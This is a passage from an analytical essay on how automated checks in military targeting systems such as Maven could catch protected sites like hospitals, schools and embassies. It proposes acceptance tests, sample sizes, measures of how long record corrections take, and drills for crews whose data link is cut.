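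The same block could easily have missed the embassy. The officer had worked out the target's location only weeks before, so that data was new. The embassy's record was out of date, but it listed an address four miles away, so a search around the target wouldn't have found it. To catch the error, the rule would have had to require a recent identification of every building near the target. In Kunduz, the hospital's entry was correct and less than a year old, so it wouldn't have triggered the block.

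Submitting the aim point, using public sources and applying an age limit would together have given a good chance of a warning in all three cases. But it is easy to choose remedies that fit three known failures. The replay doesn't show how often the same remedies would delay strikes on correctly identified targets, so that needs to be tested.

### Acceptance tests

Outsiders have little evidence on how well the current system works. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes many of the people involved with Maven as "remarkably tight-lipped" until recently. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths doesn't prove that the software was responsible, since the number and location of strikes also matter.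 But a command that wants people to trust an automated check should be able to show how it performed in tests.

The most direct test is to propose real hospitals, schools and embassies as targets under false military descriptions and count how many trigger a warning. Testers should find these protected sites through local directories, aid organisations or visits, not in the target database, because sites taken from the database can't reveal which ones it is missing. They should work in a separate copy of the system that cannot issue orders, since people at a site could be killed if its fake target entry were included in a real strike plan.

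The sample should include the different errors from the three strikes:

- a site that has moved and is still on record at its old address
- a correct request followed by an aim point on a hospital 400 metres away
- a school at the right coordinates with a military function code

If the check leads people to stop all of 59 randomly chosen test strikes, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would stop at least 95 per cent of strikes of the same kind. After only 20 successes in a row, they could be equally confident only that it would stop at least about 86 per cent. Testing the four conditions separately takes far more trials. To reach 95 per cent overall, each would have to be met about 98.7 per cent of the time, and showing that with the same confidence takes 234 trials without a failure for each condition. Separate tests are still useful for finding out which part failed. Good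 results for one country are weak evidence about the records for another.

Testers also have to include ordinary military targets, because otherwise a check that flagged everything would pass. They should run at least one test at wartime speed, with 1,000 proposed targets in a few days and the usual number of staff. Reviewers shouldn't know which proposals are fake. The results should include the share of correct warnings that reviewers dismissed and the time they spent on false ones.

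Another useful measure is the time between someone reporting a change and the corrected record reaching the people who use it. MSF's message about its three other sites in Kunduz took 24 days just to reach the no-strike list. A command could have an outside organisation report a set of test changes, then look for them in the central database, in Maven and on an aircraft. It should publish the number of corrections still pending as well as the average delay, because an average of completed corrections would leave out the 2019 remark about Minab. Nobody had made that correction by the day of the strike.

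To find sources that are hidden copies of others, testers can change one entry in the test system and see which other databases change too. If three of them show the same change overnight, an analyst should count them as one source.

The last test is a drill with the data link cut. The instructors launch an aircraft early, hold back the e-mail with the new list and disable the connection in flight. They then time how long the crew takes to notice that its list is missing or old, and record whether a headquarters can check an aim point by voice before the crew fires. Part of the drill should involve troops under simulated attack, so that the instructors can also measure how long the check delays help to them. A crew should pass if it fires on a visible attacker without the list, but fail if it fires on a building nobody has identified, even if the building turns out to be a barracks.
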